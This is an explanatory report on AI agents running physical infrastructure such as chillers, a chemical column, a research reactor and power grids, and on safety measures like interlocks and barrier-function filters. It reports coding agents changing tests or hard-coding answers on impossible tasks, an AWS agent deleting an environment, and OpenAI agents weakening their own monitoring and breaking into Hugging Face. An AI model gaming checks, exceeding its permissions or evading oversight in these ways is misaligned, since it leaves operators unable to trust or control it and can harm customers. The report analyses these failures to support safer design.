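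To measure the savings, they let the AI and Trane's conventional controller run the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. It stayed within the limits about as often as the conventional controller. This is a fairer comparison than Google's, especially since engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the trial.

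The AI saved less on hot days with high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity. Its savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was cooler weather, software fixes or retraining on more data. The trial does show that a controller can retrain daily on working equipment without obvious harm.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these trials as reinforcement learning, but would include Google's data centres only if a public primary source ruled out predictive control. Luo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The classification matters little for safety, because learned networks choose the settings either way.

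### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates a mixture of liquids by their boiling points. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, uses one to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that the process runs continuously, and that changes in temperature, heat or the incoming mixture can affect product quality and energy use. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, supported the production of that account.

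Yokogawa developed its reinforcement-learning algorithm in 2018 with NAIST, a Japanese research university. In an early field test, the algorithm controlled a column at a chemical plant for 35 days, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*. After the algorithm had controlled the column for almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, whose business JSR owned during the early test, would formally adopt it.

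This system replaced manual control. Yokogawa says the system used 40% less steam, cut carbon dioxide emissions by the same proportion and eliminated products that failed to meet specifications. But a well-tuned conventional controller might have achieved much of the same saving, so the 40% figure doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added.

A year is a long test for an AI controller, but it is too short to show how often rare accidents happen. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a year without a serious failure gives 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about three times a year. It is unclear whether the controller still learns in service. If it does, the evidence is even weaker.

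### Telecommunications networks

Telecommunications operators also describe some of their networks as highly autonomous. AI doesn't necessarily control these networks, since fixed rules can also reroute traffic around a broken link. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's autonomy more precisely, by the tools it may use to read data, the tools it may use to change the network, and the checks it cannot bypass. An agent at the lowest level retrieves and summarises information, while one at the highest level continuously changes the network and verifies the results.

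Suppose an online service slows down after a software update. An agent could search the logs and recent changes, then suggest undoing the update. An engineer would lose some time if the suggestion was wrong, but the same mistake could interrupt the service if the agent undid the update itself. Bilal and colleagues would therefore require an agent that acts on its own to pass independent checks, try the change on a small part of the system first, and reverse it if problems appear.

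Their survey of research up to August 2026 found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and use tools to diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or work in a closed loop. An operator claiming high autonomy needs evidence that its agents can change configurations or work in a closed loop, ideally with a record of how often people had to step in.

Networks have an advantage over many other kinds of infrastructure because engineers already have tools that check whether a planned change would cut off part of the network or violate a policy. But even if the old and new configurations are both sound, moving from one to the other can cause a temporary disruption. An agent's plan therefore needs checks on the order of its steps as well as on the final result.

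### Power grids

Automatic devices already protect power grids, such as relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. These devices follow fixed rules. Language-model agents are at a much earlier stage. In August 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues wrote that agents in energy systems were still rare, and that the prototypes acted on a simulator and received feedback from it.

AgentiGrid and Grid-Agent both work on copies of a grid's data. There appears to be no public account of a language-model agent sending commands from a working grid control room without human approval. Some utilities may be running private trials, but these can't yet support a public case for autonomy.

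The statement is too sweeping for AI in energy more broadly. The Illinois language model controlled a tiny physical generator, and a reinforcement-learning model has adjusted the power of a real nuclear reactor. People chose the problem each system solved.

### Purdue's reactor

PUR-1 is a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) described a test in which a team in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. Nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand. In September, Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) called what appears to be the same test the first of its kind in the United States.

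AI made the decisions in only part of the test. The team began with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. The task was to keep the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. The laboratory did not say in its announcement how long the AI was in control or how closely it held the power, so the test shows that the arrangement can work but not how well.

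An error could also have done only limited harm. Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University* gives the reactor's licensed power as 10 kW, about the power of four or five electric kettles. The reactor shuts down automatically if certain measurements pass their limits, and its safety system kept final authority over the reactor throughout the test.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin whose AI could not move the reactor's own control rods. Data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, so the twin can't send commands back along it. Instead, it commands separate equipment in the reactor pool, which moves an auxiliary rod that contains indium foils and has only a small effect on the chain reaction. This design lets researchers test a closed loop on a real reactor without giving the software access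 to the main controls.

Theos and colleagues also tested the twin as an advisory tool. Operators twice took the reactor from zero to 10% power, then to 65% and back to zero, while the twin estimated the reactor's current state and made short-term forecasts. Its power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. A controller that keeps measuring the power can correct for some of this error, but an operator who relies on a forecast before moving a rod does not yet have a measurement to check it against.

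The twin has to finish each cycle within one second to keep up with the reactor. Detailed simulations of the reactor's neutrons and heat originally took hours, so the twin models the neutrons with fast approximations learned from about 2,500 simulation runs. Sending encrypted data takes around 0.39 seconds, which leaves about 0.61 seconds for everything else. The power estimate always met the one-second limit, but the three-dimensional map of neutron flux sometimes reached the operator late because it took too long to draw.

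The twin also includes a language model, but only to answer questions. The model searches the reactor's manuals, logs and live data, and shows the operator the passages it used.

Purdue's researchers are also developing a more autonomous design, which Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, outlined in a programme review. Fixed rules first limit the available actions. A neural network forecasts the effect of each remaining action, and the software rejects any forecast to exceed a safety limit. It then scores the rest and chooses the best-scoring one. As in the cooling systems, the AI can choose only from options that people gave it.

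### What Prometheus has promised

Prometheus is a much larger project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, to use AI throughout the life of a nuclear reactor, from design and licensing to construction and operation. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy selected it in July 2026 to receive $60 million over three years. This was the largest award among the 278 projects in the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up research with AI. Prometheus has 32 partners, including Nvidia, Westinghouse and several reactor developers, and has raised more than $200 million in industry contributions.

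The laboratory's targets for Prometheus are to halve both the time needed to deploy reactors and the cost of operating them. When the department announced the awards, it still had to negotiate terms before paying any money. The laboratory announced the Purdue test nine days before the selection and paid for it from a separate research programme, so the test isn't a result of the award. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes another $60 million from Microsoft, which also supports work on automating reactor control.

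Prometheus says it plans to use "human-in-the-loop workflows", in which people remain part of the process, and it has not promised reactors without operators. How much this limits the AI will depend on whether these people approve individual commands or only supervise.

There is a commercial reason to reduce operators' role. Apte (2026) explains in *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* that a large nuclear plant produces enough power to pay for a large staff, but many small reactors in remote places would not. The article profiles Lauren Fortier of MIT, a former naval reactor operator who developed a supervisory control system for nuclear plants. She worked with a simulator, assuming that the lessons would carry over to real plants.

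### Who sets the problem

In the cooling systems, the chemical plant and the reactor test, people defined the task and the AI chose settings within it. Defining the task can be a large part of the work. For the two buildings, engineers and facility managers wrote down 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on their effects. The managers could easily recognise bad situations, but they had never had to list them all so precisely.

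Sometimes these limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. The engineers and managers then worked out together which limits were necessary, a decision that a general agent would make itself.

The record of narrow controllers is therefore weak evidence about general agents. A year of successful cooling shows that a controller can choose good settings within its limits, but not that it could have chosen those limits. Google's job scheduler is also narrow, because language models wrote its scoring rule but engineers installed the rule as fixed code.

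The evidence for narrow controllers is strongest where the process is slow and well measured and a conventional controller can take over. Cooling meets all three conditions. Engineers could give an agent the same protections, including local limits and a conventional fallback, but these would contain only the mistakes the engineers had anticipated.

| System | What it controls | Does a person approve each command? | Type of AI | Does it learn while running? | Fallback | Measured result |
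|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres, as of 2018 | Cooling equipment | No, but operators supervise | Networks that predict energy use and temperature | Yes, its training data kept growing | Neutral state, ordinary rules, operator override | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling than before, according to Google |
| Two buildings, three-month trials | Chiller plants | No | Networks that predict energy use and 24 limited quantities | Yes, with daily retraining | Local safety checks and a conventional controller | 9% and 13% less energy than the conventional controller |
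| ENEOS Materials | A distillation column | No | Reinforcement learning | Unclear | Unclear | 40% less steam than manual control, according to Yokogawa |
| Purdue's remote test | An auxiliary rod in a 10 kW reactor | No | Reinforcement learning with a physics simulation | Unclear | The reactor's own safety system | Adjusted the power remotely; no accuracy figure in the announcement |
| Purdue's twin in advisory operation | Nothing directly | Yes, the operator acts | Learned approximations of physics; a language model answers questions | Engineers recalibrate or retrain it when needed | The operator and the reactor's safety system | Power predictions off by 9.2% on average |
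| Telecommunications agents | Mostly data searches and diagnosis | Depends on the level of autonomy | Language models | Varies | Independent checks and reversal of changes, where installed | Little evidence for closed-loop operation |
| Power-grid agents | Simulated grids | No real commands to approve | Language models with solvers | Mostly no | The software can discard the modified copy | Results from simulation only |

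## How can an agent harm the system it is told to run?

An agent that runs a plant alone has to settle conflicts between limits, which engineers and managers did in the cooling trials. It can settle them badly even if its world model predicts every consequence correctly.

The A-CPES framework by Zhang, Sun and colleagues lists eight ways agents might fail in energy systems. These include relaxing a limit when a problem has no solution, passing through an unsafe state on the way to a safe one, and promising the same reserve twice. The researchers present all eight as predictions to test. They left out any failure that a reinforcement-learning controller with frozen weights could also have, which is probably why the list doesn't include an objective that omits something operators value. Tests on simulated grids have already produced that failure.

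### Changing the problem

Suppose an area needs 100 MW of electricity. The only power line in is limited to 80 MW, and local generators produce 15 MW, leaving a shortage of 5 MW. An operator asks the agent for a plan that supplies everyone within all limits. No such plan exists, but the agent can edit the problem so that the solver returns a plan anyway.

| Change to the problem | Line flow in the plan | Result of the check | What happens on the grid |
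|---|---|---|---|
| None | No plan | No solution | A person has to decide what to do |
| Cut 5 MW of demand | 80 MW | Passes | Some customers lose power |
| Raise the line's limit to 85 MW | 85 MW | Passes | The line carries 5 MW more than it should |
| Lower the demand forecast to 95 MW | 80 MW | Passes | The line carries 85 MW, which the plan doesn't show |

Of these changes, only cutting demand keeps the real line within its limit, and the agent may not have the authority to disconnect customers. Raising the limit only requires changing a number in a file, but the real line stays overloaded. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if a relay disconnects it, the area loses at least 85 MW instead of 5 MW.

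Operators sometimes run a line above its normal rating for a short time, and on a cold, windy day 85 MW might be fine. Someone who knows the line's condition and is responsible for the result has to make that judgement. The agent could choose 85 MW only because that figure makes the numbers add up.

An ordinary controller can also send a command that overloads the line, but a check against the fixed 80 MW limit will catch it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that if the agent has changed the limit, the check compares the command with the changed limit and finds no violation. AgentiGrid's checks work this way.

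*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measured how much wrong limits can weaken a check that simulates each proposed action on a small grid model and rejects any that break a limit. When the real line ratings were 5% below the ones in the check, it accepted 10% of the unsafe actions, and when they were 20% below, it accepted 30%. In the example, the real limit of 80 MW is about 6% below the edited one. Rafy lowered every line's real rating by the same proportion. An agent would instead raise the limit that blocks its plan, so the check would miss that overload every time.

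### What agents do with impossible tasks

There appears to be no public report of an agent relaxing a limit on a working grid, but coding agents have changed tests so that their programs pass, much as an agent running a grid might change a line's limit so that its plan passes. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose designers altered the tests that judge a program so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the task description. Agents commonly changed the tests or wrote the expected answers directly into the program instead of reporting that the task was inconsistent.

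Tasks with no valid solution are useful to researchers. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that any success an agent reports on them must come from a shortcut.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created impossible tasks by running several agents on ordinary tasks and then removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and over 94% of a sample checked by hand were truly impossible. An agent that has no authority to cut demand is in a similar position, because it lacks the one command that would solve its problem.

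The agents were instructed to first judge whether each task was possible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases, the lowest rate among nine models, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

In these tests, continuing mostly wasted computing time, since the agent kept trying until it failed. Continuing becomes dangerous in a plant when the agent can also edit its own limits, as in the corrupted-test experiments.

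### An unsafe state on the way to a safe one

An agent's plan can end within every limit of the real system and still break one along the way. Suppose an area receives 80 MW over two identical power lines, A and B, which carry 40 MW each and have a limit of 60 MW each. A repair crew needs line A switched off, so the agent has to replace it with an identical spare, line C. The final state is safe because B and C carry 40 MW each. But if the agent switches off A before connecting C, B has to carry all 80 MW in the meantime, which is 20 MW over its limit.

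If the agent connects line C first, the three lines carry about 27 MW each until it disconnects A. If it disconnects A first, line B has to carry all 80 MW until C is connected. If the agent pauses to evaluate the result between those two steps, the overload lasts until the language model finishes its reply. Both sequences end in the same state, so checking only the final state would not distinguish them.

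Agents that work by trial and error routinely put the system into unsafe states before correcting them. In an example session from Rojas and colleagues, an agent disconnects a line on a simulated grid and recalculates the power flows. It finds that the voltage at two junctions is now too high, then lowers the generators' settings to correct it. This is a sensible way to search in a simulator, because no real equipment is affected. If the agent worked the same way on a real grid, customers near those junctions would receive excessive voltage until the agent corrected it.

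An agent can avoid this by searching on a copy of the system and sending commands only after it has simulated the whole sequence. The simulation still has to include each intermediate state, and the real equipment has to respond in the planned order. For computer networks, Bilal and colleagues consider this transition a bigger challenge than finding the new configuration.

### One reserve promised twice

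The agent might find another way to cover the area's 5 MW shortfall. A local warehouse has a 5 MW battery, and the warehouse's own agent agrees to discharge it during the evening peak. But the company that manages the battery has already promised the same 5 MW to the national grid operator in case a power station fails. The two operators' records now list a total of 10 MW from a battery that can supply only 5 MW.

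Each agent's reasoning may look correct on its own, since the battery is charged, nobody is using it, and its owner has agreed, but the agents' promises can still conflict. Zhang, Sun and colleagues predict this failure where agents delegate to other agents at several levels, because no single agent sees all the promises. They also note that a signed commitment cannot be withdrawn, so an audit may find the conflict only after the agents have committed.

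The arrangement could work for a long time before anyone notices the conflict. If each operator independently needs the battery in 1% of hours, both will need it at the same time for about one hour per year. But a heatwave can raise local demand and cause power stations to fail on the same evening. If each operator needs the battery in half of the hours when the other does, they will both need it for about 44 hours per year, mostly when the grid is already under strain.

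People can double-book a reserve too, which is why grid operators keep registers of reserve capacity. Agents could make such conflicts more common by making many small deals faster than anyone updates the register. There appears to be no published case yet, in simulation or in practice, so the evidence is weaker than for the other failures.

### An objective that leaves something out

Suppose the operator does let the agent disconnect customers and tells it to find the missing 5 MW at the lowest cost. A factory would pause its machines for $3,000. Disconnecting a residential district costs nothing in the agent's calculation, because households receive no compensation. The agent disconnects the district, and will do so again on the next hot evening. Its model of the grid is accurate and it has broken no limit, but nobody told it that keeping the homes powered is worth more than $3,000 or that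 the same people shouldn't lose power every time.

Any optimiser can make this mistake. An agent might do better because it can read the rules on disconnection and may have information that some people depend on medical equipment at home. But it can also do worse, because it has to turn a short request into an objective and may choose the wrong one, as two language models did in Konjicija and Peleš's cost-cutting test.

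The software around the language model can replace the user's goal with a different one. At the end of each search, AgentiGrid uses the model to classify the user's goal, then picks the best attempt on that basis. If the classification fails, the program defaults to the lowest cost. If the user had asked how much load the grid could bear, it would then pick the attempt with the least added load. Konjicija and Peleš suggest giving agents reference material with precise definitions and engineers' priorities, for example that a possible blackout matters more than a rise in cost. This should help with the omissions that engineers can foresee.

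Stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents that consider an option that meets a requirement but choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. In its example, an agent adding a feature to a Python library chose a design that kept a certain error, although the task didn't ask for this, and the program failed two of its 69 tests. A grid agent might similarly read a rule about reserves and consider a plan that follows it, but choose a plan that breaks the rule because that plan involves less switching.

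### Incidents in computing infrastructure

Some agents already have authority over cloud computing systems. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had an interruption to a service that customers use to examine their costs. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Those people said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also made the changes without the normally required approval from a second person.

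Amazon confirmed the interruption to Reuters but disputes the explanation. In its published reply, Amazon attributes it to a misconfigured access role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. Amazon says the interruption was brief, without giving a length, and affected only one service in one of its 39 regions. It also says no customers contacted it about the problem. The Decoder quotes the company as calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

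Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that this disruption had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and in its published reply it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The December interruption is therefore better established.

The two accounts of that interruption can both be true. Excessive permissions would explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. If the newspaper's account is right, the case also resembles the switching example, because the recreated environment may have been sound but customers had no service until it was ready. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and one or two incidents are too few to show whether they are.

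Amazon's second published statement is about outages on its shopping site. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates it to 11 March. Amazon says that one outage involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the outages involved code written by AI, and that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The AI tool only gave advice and a person acted on it, but this didn't prevent the outage.

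According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, which might be an example of "benign" over-persistence. In a more serious case earlier that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* reports that the agents' tasks were impossible as configured, and that they searched for workarounds instead of reporting the problem.

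### How far these cases carry over to physical plants

Coding agents can usually run almost any command on the computers they use. A plant's engineers can give an agent far less freedom, for example by letting it change only one setpoint within a fixed range. Plants also have local controllers and interlocks, simple independent devices that force equipment into a safe state at a fixed limit. If the agent raises the line's limit in a planning file, the relay on the real line keeps its old setting. However, the relay protects only the line, so it might respond to a 5 MW overload by cutting power to the whole area.

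Mistakes in a plant are often harder to reverse than mistakes in software. Amazon could recreate a deleted computing environment, but a utility may wait many months to replace a burnt-out transformer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may have completed an action before the monitoring system identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done.

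Stopping an agent partway through a sequence of actions can make things worse. If a monitoring system halts the agent after it has disconnected line A but before it has connected line C, line B stays overloaded until somebody finishes the job. OpenAI says that its interface has no general way to resume a conversation that monitoring has stopped, and it advises developers to have the responsible person review any changes already made. In a control room, line B would keep heating up while that person worked out what the agent had been doing.

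None of this evidence shows how often such failures would occur in a plant. The experiments used tasks designed to be impossible, and the incidents became public because something had gone wrong. But unsolvable problems may not be rare for a grid agent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues expect them to become routine as grids rely more on wind and solar power, which is one of their main reasons for wanting agents. Agents would then regularly face the kind of problem that has led coding agents to take shortcuts.

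### When many sites fail together

An error by one battery's agent affects only that battery, but if agents at many sites use the same language model, they may all make the same error at once. Suppose 100 sites each supply 5 MW from a battery, each site's agent fails on 1% of days, and the grid can cope with losing ten sites.

| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed sites per day | 1 | 1 |
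| Days on which more than ten sites fail | About 6 in a billion | 1 in 100 |

Real systems would fall somewhere between the two columns, because sites that run the same model still have different equipment and data. Testing a single site can't show where a system falls, because each site fails equally often in both columns.

Buying models from different suppliers should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026) cites experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Language models may have more in common than those programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

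An agent and the software that checks it can also share an error, because both usually rely on the same state estimate and equipment records. If an outdated record lists the line's limit as 85 MW, the agent will propose 85 MW and the check will approve it, even though neither has changed anything. Qianxue Xia argues that their agreement then reflects a common cause rather than independent confirmation. Someone could also cause such errors deliberately by tampering with the agent's inputs.

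Sites can cause trouble together even when none of them has made a mistake. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes factories, buildings and batteries that continuously decide when to generate, store, use or sell electricity. If the price falls at two o'clock, 1,000 waterworks might all start a 100 kW pump then. Each saves money, but together they add 100 MW of demand, equal to that of the whole area in the earlier example. Ordinary timers can cause the same surge. Agents could avoid it by spreading out their starting times, but only if their goals or the price give them a reason to.

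The World Economic Forum presents such sites mainly as a benefit because they can absorb changes in supply and respond to prices. That is plausible as long as they respond in varied ways. A thousand batteries stabilise the grid when each covers part of a shortfall, but if all of them switch at the same price, they may turn the shortfall into a surplus.

### AI and the grid depend on each other

Agents also need electricity, which links their failures to those of the grid. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which proposes a resilience agenda for AI in infrastructure, describes a mutual dependence in which AI is becoming essential to managing energy, transport and communications, while the data centres that run it need power, water and telecommunications.

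If a utility's agent runs in a distant data centre, a storm that damages the grid can also cut the data centre's power or its connection to the utility. The agent then becomes unavailable just as the utility needs to restore supply. Staff have to do the work without it, so the data centre may also wait longer for power. Most large data centres have backup generators that can cover a short power cut, but these don't help if the telecommunications link has failed. A data centre failure can also disrupt the grid, because when a large one suddenly disconnects, generators produce more power than customers are using and must quickly reduce their output.

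These links will matter more as data centres grow. The World Economic Forum cites an estimate from the International Energy Agency that their electricity use could roughly double by 2030. Pendleton and colleagues add that investment in AI is concentrated in a few companies, and that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene as AI replaces their labour.

An AI service can also become unavailable without any fault on the grid. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage took many companies' websites and apps offline, including ChatGPT, according to the Financial Times. If many utilities had relied on agents hosted there, they could all have lost them on the same day. A utility can reduce this risk by running a model on its own computers, but it would have to maintain them and might have to accept a less capable model. Simple local controllers, like the one at the tank, would keep working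 without the agent, but somebody would have to find the area's missing 5 MW.

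## Can unsafe commands be stopped before they reach the plant?

Plant controllers and operators have always made mistakes, so engineers install separate protection to keep those mistakes from damaging the equipment. The same protection can work for an AI agent. More elaborate kinds act earlier and disturb the plant less, but they depend more on a model of the plant and on measurements from it.

### Interlocks and safety systems

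The tank's interlock can be a float switch at 4.5 m. When the water lifts the float, the switch cuts the pump's power, whatever the agent, the twin or the local controller commands. The switch contains no model and no setting that software can change. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls such a device a trip and uses "interlock" for a device that blocks a dangerous action in advance, such as the mechanism that keeps a lift's doors shut while it moves.

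HSE advises against trips that reset themselves, unless there is a good reason. If the float switch restarted the pump whenever the water fell by a centimetre, a faulty agent could hold the tank at its limit all night without anyone finding out why.

Larger plants have safety-instrumented systems, whose sensors, logic and valves serve only to bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers normally keep them separate from the ordinary control system. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, says one reason is to make it less likely that a single cause disables both. It wrote its guidance because control and safety systems are becoming more integrated, and buyers need to check that enough separation remains.

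An interlock reduces the harm from a bad controller but doesn't remove it. Suppose the float switch fails one time in 100 when it is needed. The tank will then go over its limit about once a century if the controller drives it to the limit once a year, but about once every eight years if an agent drives it there once a month. HSE therefore expects designers to consider how often the safety system will have to act because the ordinary control system has failed. Engineers can't easily estimate this for an agent that changes every night.

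HSE's guidance limits how far a waterworks can cite its agent's reliability as a reason to omit a float switch. An operator cannot claim a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for a control system unless it engineers the controller as safety equipment. By the 3 ÷ n rule, demonstrating a rate of one per 100,000 hours from operation alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years with an unchanged agent.

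Interlocks also need testing, because a jammed switch looks the same as a working one until the water reaches it. If the switch jams once in ten years on average, and only an annual test reveals the fault, it is jammed about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

### Two tanks that overflowed

A fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, had much the same protection as the tank in the example. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official British account, petrol was flowing into one of the depot's tanks on 11 December 2005 when the level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The gauge fed three alarms set at successively higher levels, and none sounded because the reading never reached the lowest of those levels.

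An independent switch above them should have closed the valves automatically. Its test lever had to be held in the working position by a padlock. The installers left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it only prevented tampering. Petrol began to spill at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

The gauge had stuck intermittently since August, and neither the managers nor the maintenance contractor responded effectively. The three alarms gave no more protection than one, since they all relied on that gauge. The switch was independent of the gauge, but nobody had made sure it worked.

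That same month, the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri overfilled and collapsed. Backup probes were supposed to shut the plant down if water touched them. Investigators found that employees of Ameren, the plant's owner, had raised the probes so high that the water never reached them (St. Louis Public Radio, *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir*, 2007). Pumps filled the reservoir every night with nobody on site. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*, the company filled it as high as possible because every extra foot of water meant more electricity to sell.

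An agent that saves money by running close to a limit would give a waterworks a similar reason to raise its float switch. The agent wouldn't need access to the switch, since the staff could raise it.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Cutting the power is a crude response, and many plants need to keep running. In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the plant until the plant nears a limit, and then a simple, proven controller takes over. A monitor checks the plant and the proposed commands and selects which controller to use.

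Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its second, simpler controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second one can handle. Nobody has to prove that each command from the normal controller is right, as long as the second controller could still recover afterwards.

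*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes similar protection already in service on fighter aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the unproven controller was a person, but the system would have responded the same way to a faulty autopilot.

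The monitor has to act before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose it is night, the town draws no water, and the pump is delivering 360 m³ per hour. To avoid a pressure surge in the pipes, the simple controller slows the pump evenly to a stop over five minutes. In that time the pump delivers another 15 m³, which raises the level by 0.15 m. To keep the level below 4.5 m, the simple controller must take over by 4.35 m. At 4.4 m with the pump at full speed, the tank is still within its limit, but the level will pass 4.5 m before the controller can bring the pump to a gentle stop.

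Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that respect every limit now from safe states, in which the plant can go on respecting them. They compare this to a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet. In symbols, a set of states S within the limits is safe under a given controller if

x(0) in S means that x(t) is in S at every later time t

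where x is the plant's state. For a simple plant, engineers can calculate S in advance. For a complicated one, a twin can compute a rollout of what would happen if the agent's command went through and the simple controller then took over. The monitor accepts the command if the rollout stays within the limits and ends in a state that the simple controller can hold. If it later finds no new safe path, the plant follows the last one that passed. Even an untrusted AI can therefore propose recovery plans, as long as the monitor checks them first. But prediction errors can grow over a long rollout, so a recovery that takes hours is harder to guarantee than one that takes minutes.

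Like the fixed setpoint range described earlier, this arrangement covers every later version of a system that improves itself. According to Sha, engineers first have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple parts, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they planned for. The first condition no longer holds if a self-improving twin also retrains the model that the monitor uses for its rollouts. Hobbs and colleagues add that even with this protection, engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

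People may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, and used the results to set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. Operators at a waterworks might similarly bypass a monitor that keeps stopping the pump for no good reason.

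### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter reduces such disruption by adjusting the agent's command instead of replacing the controller. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the standard mathematics. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the plant is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge, so the safe set is every state x for which

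h(x) ≥ 0

The filter then allows only commands for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h(x)

Here α is a positive constant, though the general theory also allows other increasing functions of h. Far from the edge, h is large and the plant may approach it quickly. As h shrinks, the plant has to approach more slowly, and at the edge it can't move any further outwards. If u* is the agent's command, the filter sends the allowed command u that minimizes (u − u*)².

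For the tank, h is 4.5 m minus the level. With a demand of 300 m³ per hour, a floor area of 100 m² and α = 1 per hour, the condition becomes

pump flow ≤ 300 + 100 × (4.5 − level)

If the pump has a variable speed and the agent always commands 360 m³ per hour, the filter has these effects:

| Level | Highest flow allowed | Flow the filter sends |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 450 m³ per hour | 360, unchanged |
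| 3.9 m | 360 m³ per hour | 360, unchanged |
| 4.2 m | 330 m³ per hour | 330 |
| 4.5 m | 300 m³ per hour | 300, and the level stops rising |

This works only if the model is right. Suppose demand is really 264 m³ per hour, as in the earlier example where the twin had confused a worn pump with a healthy one. Assuming the pump delivers the commanded flow, the filter still allows 300 m³ per hour at 4.5 m, so the water keeps rising until the allowed flow falls to 264, at 4.86 m. Doubling α would halve the overshoot to 0.18 m, but the filter would start to act later, at 4.2 m instead of 3.9 m. More generally, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances, a filter keeps the plant inside an enlarged version of the safe set.

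The equipment must also be able to carry out the correction. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires that in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the condition. A filter could protect the 1.5 m fire reserve in the same way as the high limit, but if the town draws 400 m³ per hour and the pump can deliver only 360, no command will stop the level from falling. The filter would have to build up a larger reserve before the peak, which requires a demand forecast.

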